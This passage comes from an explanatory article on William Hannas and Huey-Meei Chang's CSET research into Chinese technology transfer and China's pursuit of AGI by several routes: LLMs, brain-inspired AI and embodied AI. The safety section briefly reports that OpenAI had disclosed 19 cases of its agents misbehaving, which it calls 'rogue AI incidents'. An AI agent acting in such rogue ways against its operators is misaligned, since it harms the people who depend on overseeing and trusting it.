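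That is a better argument than the 95 percent estimate, for which Hannas offered no evidence. But without access to secret reporting, the center's analysts would have a harder time telling which of thousands of published projects China's military cares about. Hannas told the House that nobody outside the intelligence community ever objects to the idea. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence didn't respond when The Washington Times asked about his remarks. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology-policy group, also called for a dedicated open-source organization. Tarun Chhabra, the memo's first author, joined the National Security Council staff in 2021, but Hannas was still asking for the center more than two years later.

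### Five measures for the Senate

In July 2025 Hannas told the Senate committee that theft matters now because America's lead has shrunk, and that the only sure remedy is to rebuild American research and industry whatever China does. He also proposed five interim measures, some of which the government had already partly put in place.

1. **Collect data on China's transfer practices and share it with companies and university compliance offices.** The National Science Foundation had begun funding a center for this in 2024, led by the University of Washington. About five weeks after the hearing, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued a 40-page report for universities on foreign spying, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. One report falls well short of the persistent tracking Hannas wants, and the timing doesn't show that he prompted it.
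2. **Tell foreign researchers in America, and Americans doing business in China, what the law allows.** Several agencies already published guidance on export controls and disclosure, each for its own rules.
3. **Make members of China's overseas support guilds, talent programs and lobbying groups register as foreign agents.** The existing registration law exempts people engaged only in genuine academic or scientific work, so many of those he has in mind could stay outside it unless Congress changed it.
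4. **Require people who receive US government funding to report contacts with China and travel there.** A presidential memorandum of January 2021 told funding agencies to collect details of researchers' foreign jobs and support. In 2022 Congress barred members of "malign" foreign talent programs from federal research awards. Neither step covers every contact, as his proposal would.
5. **Place people who favor US interests inside China's transfer network.** If an agency has done this, it would have kept it secret.

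The third and fifth proposals carry the most risk for innocent people. Hannas and Chang count about two dozen major Chinese-American professional associations, some of which claim more than 10,000 members, and many people presumably join to find jobs and friends. If the United States planted informants in these associations, China would also have a reason to suspect every member who visited.

Hannas's list of proposed policies has become more defensive since 2019. That year, he and Chang proposed five policies, including making it easier for people with AI skills to immigrate, which isn't among the five he gave the Senate.

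Some of Hannas's colleagues think the existing rules don't go far enough. Jeffrey Stoff, who wrote the chapter on talent programs in the 2021 book, founded the Center for Research Security & Integrity. Its report, CRSI (2026), includes case studies of what the center classes as critical-risk collaborations and federally funded research, along with a list of Chinese defense laboratories.

### Academic exchange and the cost of suspicion

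The main objection to this approach is that it puts ordinary scientific contact under suspicion. Emily Weinstein, then Hannas's colleague at CSET, and Ainikki Riikonen raised a version of this objection in Lawfare in June 2021. According to CSET, they argued that the Justice Department's China Initiative was counterproductive to American innovation. The department had started the initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, but it also charged academics with failing to disclose ties to China. Agents arrested one of them, MIT engineering professor Gang Chen, in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022.

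Weinstein and Riikonen were criticizing a prosecution program, not Hannas's books. But Chen's case shows what can go wrong with a category defined by uncertainty about the law. Investigators who start from a suspicious kind of relationship, such as advising a Chinese institution, will find many people who have done nothing illegal.

Hannas comes closest to a reply in his earlier work. In 2013 he and his co-authors denied that China's spies prefer ethnic Chinese recruits, which weakens the case for profiling. In 2019 he and Chang judged that the main practices behind AI transfers "are not illegal", and they wanted clear standards for deciding which ones matter. His second proposal to the Senate, to tell people what the law allows, would also protect researchers from unknowingly breaking rules. None of this deals with the chance that scientists will avoid legitimate work with China, or leave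 the United States, because they fear an investigation.

Analysts also disagree about how open basic research should be. Hannas told the House that China is weak in basic science and therefore eager to get foreign research before anyone has patented it. He noted, with apparent approval, that the National Science Foundation had begun to ask whether such research should be so open. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who testified beside him, agreed that China was weak in basic science but concluded that America should "double down in basic research" and trust its ability to out-innovate its rivals. He warned that restricting research would make the country less innovative, because fewer people would exchange ideas. The Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, likewise recommends engagement over "scientific isolationism".

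Settling this would require knowing how much the United States loses and gains through open exchange. Hannas told the Senate that the loss is "not quantifiable" but obvious from the importance China attaches to acquiring foreign technology. China's effort is good evidence that China benefits but weaker evidence that the United States loses, since a joint project can help both sides. That evidence also doesn't account for what Chinese scientists contribute to American laboratories.

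## Studying Chinese AI at CSET with Huey-Meei Chang

Huey-Meei Chang is Hannas's usual co-author on Chinese AI. According to her CSET biography, *Huey-Meei Chang*, she took a degree in mathematical statistics at National Taipei University and worked as a data analyst at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. After moving to the United States, she taught Chinese-language document analysis at government agencies for 12 years. She joined CSET in 2019.

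Daniel Chou, a CSET data scientist, collects and processes the data and co-wrote all six reports discussed below. The team gets technical judgments from specialists such as Maximilian Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist who co-wrote two of the reports.

Their main claim is that China is pursuing AGI by several routes at once. The most familiar is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The others include brain-inspired AI, whose design draws on how brains are built or work, and embodied AI, which acts in the world through a robot, drone or vehicle.

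### How the team searches

*China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), a CSET report, gives the fullest account of the method. Hannas, Chang, Riesenhuber and Chou wanted to know whether Chinese scientists who talk about AGI are doing research that could lead to it. They began with skills that AI then lacked or performed badly, such as planning, common sense and learning new things without forgetting old ones. They sorted these into a dozen topics, wrote Chinese and English search terms for each, and used them to search CSET's collection of scholarly databases, a large Chinese journal database and the open internet. This produced about 500 documents, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

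A paper then earned two points if an expert judged its content significant, and one point each for a good journal, a national-level funder, frequent citation and frequent downloads. About a third of the papers scored three or more, and the team looked for other work by the people who wrote them. The team also searched funding codes, institutes' websites and conference proceedings, and after several rounds of pruning had 850 papers.

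Next they had to identify the authors, which drew on Hannas's first specialty. Zhu Songchun, for example, has an unambiguous name in characters, but an English-language journal may print it as "Zhu, S." The team couldn't match 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications to their names in characters. In a footnote they cited *Asia's Orthographic Dilemma* as a definitive book on the problem.

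The papers had more than 2,000 authors and covered all twelve topics. The team concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously." But the team had picked the papers by hand and excluded thousands on routine applications, so the 850 are evidence that such research exists but little help in estimating its share of Chinese AI. Only 61 discuss AGI in general terms. The rest are on subjects such as pattern recognition and robot navigation, which AI researchers everywhere study, often for use in ordinary products. Without a matching set of American papers, nobody can tell whether China is unusual.

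Hannas and his co-authors acknowledged several limits. Countries don't publish all their strategic research, the team had no access to the full text of Chinese dissertations, and outsiders can't reproduce the expert's choices. They also accepted that imitating human thought may not be the quickest way to AGI.

They wrote that five Beijing institutions account for 70 percent of the papers, which is almost certainly too high. They got the figure by adding up the five totals, which counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of the institutions, and the five work closely together. Beijing would probably still come first in a correct count.

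### From brain science to "general AI"

The series began with *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which focused mainly on a strict form of brain-inspired AI. Researchers describe mathematically what brain cells do, then reproduce that behavior on a computer. One example is the spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons send pulses at particular moments, as real ones do. The paper also covered brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer.

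They found 30 Chinese institutions doing such work, with an average founding year of 2013. The average for China's new AI colleges and institutes was 2017, and the team took the gap as a sign that China had combined brain science with AI before its government focused on AI itself. They called the comparison imperfect, but that understates the problem, because the list of AI colleges and institutes covers only 2015 to 2019. Its average would have been near 2017 almost regardless of the history.

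The team also sent a survey to nearly 850 Chinese researchers in early 2020, during the Spring Festival and the first COVID-19 outbreak. Only 49 answered. Of these, 74 percent thought brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI, and about 84 percent expected it to have more impact over the next five years than competing approaches. The second forecast was wrong, as LLMs had far more impact by 2025. In *China’s National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2024 interview for The Diplomat, Hannas told Kuo (2024) that 84 percent of Chinese AI scientists in a survey had credited brain-inspired AI with "a higher likelihood of success," apparently referring to the 2020 survey. If so, the figure represented about 41 people who had answered before ChatGPT existed.

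In 2020 the team saw no sign that an AGI breakthrough was imminent. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) described some 30 organizations working toward what they called "general AI", meaning AI that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations. The list differed from the 2020 one and added companies building LLMs, such as Baidu, whose ERNIE 3.0 Titan had 260 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The team chose organizations by their standing, accomplishments, publications and stated goals.

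They also described a large failure of their own. Until 2021, they hadn't noticed that Wuhan University's School of Information Management had published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other organization they counted, and the second most in 2020. They had seen two unusually large brain-mapping grants to Wuhan scientists, worth about $13 million together, but set them aside as outliers. They used the episode to argue for a permanent monitoring system. The episode also shows that analysts searching open sources can miss something big if they don't already suspect it.

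Hannas and Chang connected this research to technology transfer in *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which they edited for Routledge. Hannas told Kuo that they looked for AI examples of the transfer channels they already knew. They found every channel in use, from talent programs to professional associations abroad. He thinks this borrowing complements China's own AI research.

### Chinese criticisms of LLMs

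*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected public statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubted that LLMs alone would lead to AGI. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, thought human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world." Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University complained that LLMs use computing power inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, said LLMs are weak at logical reasoning and don't know when they are wrong.

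The harshest critic was Zhu Songchun, who ran a laboratory at UCLA for 18 years before founding the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020. He compared China's achievements with LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Tang's doubts carry more weight than Zhu's, because Tang was criticizing technology he builds, whereas Zhu founded his institute on the premise that LLMs are a dead end.

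The team then looked for the same doubts in research papers. They found 78 that dealt with both LLMs and AGI, reviewed 63, and highlighted 24 that address problems with LLMs. These papers are weaker evidence than the statements because several of the 24 are about ways to adapt LLMs or adjust them more efficiently, which people do when they expect to keep using a technology.

These criticisms date from 2023 and 2024. The newest American system the team discussed was OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024. Hannas and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that LLMs had no explicit mechanism for reasoning and that attempts to improve them didn't solve the underlying problem. They thought the models might be good enough for cover letters and travel plans.

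Later results have made the team's claims about reasoning outdated. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model, with no human input, had found the core of a proof overturning a central assumption of computer science. Claude is one of the LLMs the team named in January 2025.

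Hannas could answer that developers have added a good deal to these systems since 2024, including software that checks their proofs, and that some of his Chinese critics had predicted LLMs would need additions. But the additions that worked for mathematics weren't models of the brain or robot bodies. Mathematical results also don't settle whether LLMs understand the physical world, which was Zhang's complaint, or whether anyone can make them behave reliably.

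### Wuhan and embodied AI

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025) covers a city the team had missed earlier and describes two projects in the same high-tech zone. In May 2021, Huawei, the zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a platform to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. The second project began in November 2022, when Peking University led the creation of an institute in Wuhan, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

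The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society of millions of people. Its developers want officials to use it to test policies and get early warning of problems, and Zhu also mentioned using it to monitor population flow. The AI is supposed to become more capable by interacting with the people it helps to govern. Hannas and colleagues expected Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it showed promise.

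The evidence for these plans comes largely from developers, local newspapers and officials, all of whom had reason to make the plans sound impressive. The team quoted a funding guide from China's National Natural Science Foundation to show that the central government backed the simulator. In the quoted passage, the foundation calls for realistic simulations of interacting AI agents but mentions neither Wuhan nor the simulator.

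The computing figures are also less impressive than they look. Wuhan's AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). If that figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic usual in AI, about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match it, and the largest American companies were already using tens of thousands of them. The projected 2025 total for the whole city was 75 times the center's capacity.

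In *China's Embodied AI* (December 2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues widened the subject to the whole country and explained the theory behind embodied AI. They argued that an LLM learns from people's descriptions of the world, while a robot learns from the world itself, which provides corrections and endless data. Networked robots can also share what each has learned.

Hannas and Chang, whose coauthors now included Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, found official support for embodied AI at every level. Beijing's city government planned to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots between 2025 and 2027 and to build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). In March 2025, China's premier included embodied intelligence in his annual work report for the first time. A Chinese standards document grades embodied systems in stages, ending with AGI.

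The academic output was modest but growing quickly. Tsinghua University led with 43 papers between January 2022 and September 2025, and the top dozen institutions together had about 200. The team admitted that embodiment won't automatically lead to AGI, and that much of this work might just produce better robots. As of July 2026, this was the newest report on Chang's CSET page.

### Why a lag in LLMs might be small comfort

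Hannas's strongest argument is that America's lead in LLMs may not get it to AGI first, because nobody knows which kind of AI will get there. American companies have invested heavily in LLMs. China builds them too, but its government also supports alternatives. If LLMs turn out to be enough, China is close behind and can copy what works. If they aren't, American companies will have to start again in fields where Chinese laboratories have years of experience. Chang told Kuo (2024), in *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*, that LLMs "may end up at a dead end" and that the advantage of getting to advanced AI first might be irreversible.

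The argument doesn't require any particular alternative to succeed, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it. But they reduce the value of the insurance, because they make it more likely that LLMs, with additions, will do most of what is needed.

Its value also depends on how much China spends on the alternatives, which the team hasn't established. In 2023 they wrote that measuring this would be useful but wasn't their goal. They have published only a few figures. From incomplete data, Hannas and colleagues counted 69 National Natural Science Foundation grants for brain-related AI in 2018, worth $8.1 million, and 49 in 2019, worth $5.6 million, leaving out the two large Wuhan grants. They noted that local money usually supplements such grants. Even so, the sums are tiny beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China, the United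 States, and the AI Race*, American firms are investing in models, chips and data centers.

A bigger difficulty is that the routes overlap. China's industry ministry wants humanoid robots to have a "brain" based on large AI models. Pu Muming, who heads a major Chinese neuroscience consortium, likewise thinks an LLM can serve as a robot's brain. If embodied AI depends on LLMs, a country behind in LLMs will also have weaker robots. Spiking networks and brain mapping depend less on LLMs, but they seem further from practical success.

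Hannas and colleagues (2025) compared approaches to AGI that don't use LLMs with solar panels, a market China came to dominate after its government decided early to invest. But while nobody has yet shown that AGI without LLMs works, solar panels already worked when China began to subsidize them, and the task was to make them cheaper.

### Does Beijing want AGI or better factories?

Many analysts think Hannas has misread China's priorities. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a race to AGI "a powerful, yet misleading narrative", because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) is subtitled "Adoption Over AGI". Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarizes a similar argument in Foreign Policy by two analysts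 who wanted the United States, too, to concentrate on practical uses.

In *China's Artificial General Intelligence* (CSET, August 2025), Hannas and Chang replied to op-eds by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center. They agreed that American companies focus too narrowly on LLMs and that China is better at spreading AI through its society, but they denied that China had de-emphasized AGI. In their view, China pursues AGI and the spread of AI together, because Chinese scientists expect AI to become more general by working in factories, homes and streets.

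This is a good answer to anyone who thinks practical AI and AGI are rival goals, but it also makes the dispute harder to settle. A government that cared only about productivity would still build and fund robot centers, so most of the evidence in the December 2025 report fits either view. Institutions with little commercial purpose are better evidence. China has a state-backed institute, BIGAI, with AGI in its name, and in October 2022 it gained a national laboratory for the same subject. Outside CSET, the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, called AGI "a top-priority project" in the Party's technology planning and cited a State Council plan of August 2025 with AGI-related targets.

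Part of the disagreement is about the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence". In a 2022 report, Hannas and colleagues rejected "AGI" as a label because it suggests human-like intelligence, and argued that the Chinese term means broadly capable AI, whether or not it reaches a human level. A CSET translator cited that report to explain the choice of "general purpose" over "AGI" in Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. But in the second half of 2025, Hannas and Chang told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that the Chinese and English terms are interchangeable and that "both sides are talking the same endgame." They based this on thousands of Chinese documents, many of which print "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term.

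They may be right about scientists such as Zhu and Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who openly looks forward to superintelligence. Their 2022 reading seems safer when applied to officials. A city government that calls for "general" AI may only want software that can do many jobs, and according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, official Chinese statements tend to be more cautious than the American debate. China's government is therefore funding people who want AGI, which is most of what Hannas set out to prove. It is still unclear whether its leaders share that ambition or would give up much else to reach AGI first.

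### Safety and the risks of a race

Hannas told Kuo in 2024 that his team's greatest concern was that China's rulers would use advanced AI to keep themselves in power "under the guise of 'safety'". He also listed military uses, influence operations and, at the extreme, mind control through brain-computer interfaces.

Zhu's work shows how safety and political control can overlap. He wants to build values into an AI from the start, so that they guide what it explores and learns. Companies mostly train an LLM first and then correct its bad answers, and Hannas and colleagues (2025) doubted that such corrections would carry over to new situations. Their doubt has since gained some support, as OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). But Hannas and colleagues gave no evidence that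 Zhu's method works better. They also expected the values to be the Party's, and in the Wuhan report they found it hard to imagine an outcome compatible with Western freedom of choice and expression.

The team has consistently favored talking to Chinese scientists. In the 2020 survey, 96 percent of respondents wanted international agreements on the safety of advanced AI, and Hannas and his co-authors urged the US government to identify Chinese scientists who could lead such efforts. In 2023 they said that an unrestrained race was risky, but that it was also risky for the United States to restrict only itself or to sign agreements nobody can verify.

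They wanted both countries to keep their research visible to each other, and cited the Cold War "missile gap" as a warning about secrecy. In the late 1950s, Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built more of their own in response, although it was actually behind. The example supports their case for better monitoring. It is also a reason to be careful with claims like Hannas's own, since exaggerating China's progress toward AGI could push the United States into the same mistake.
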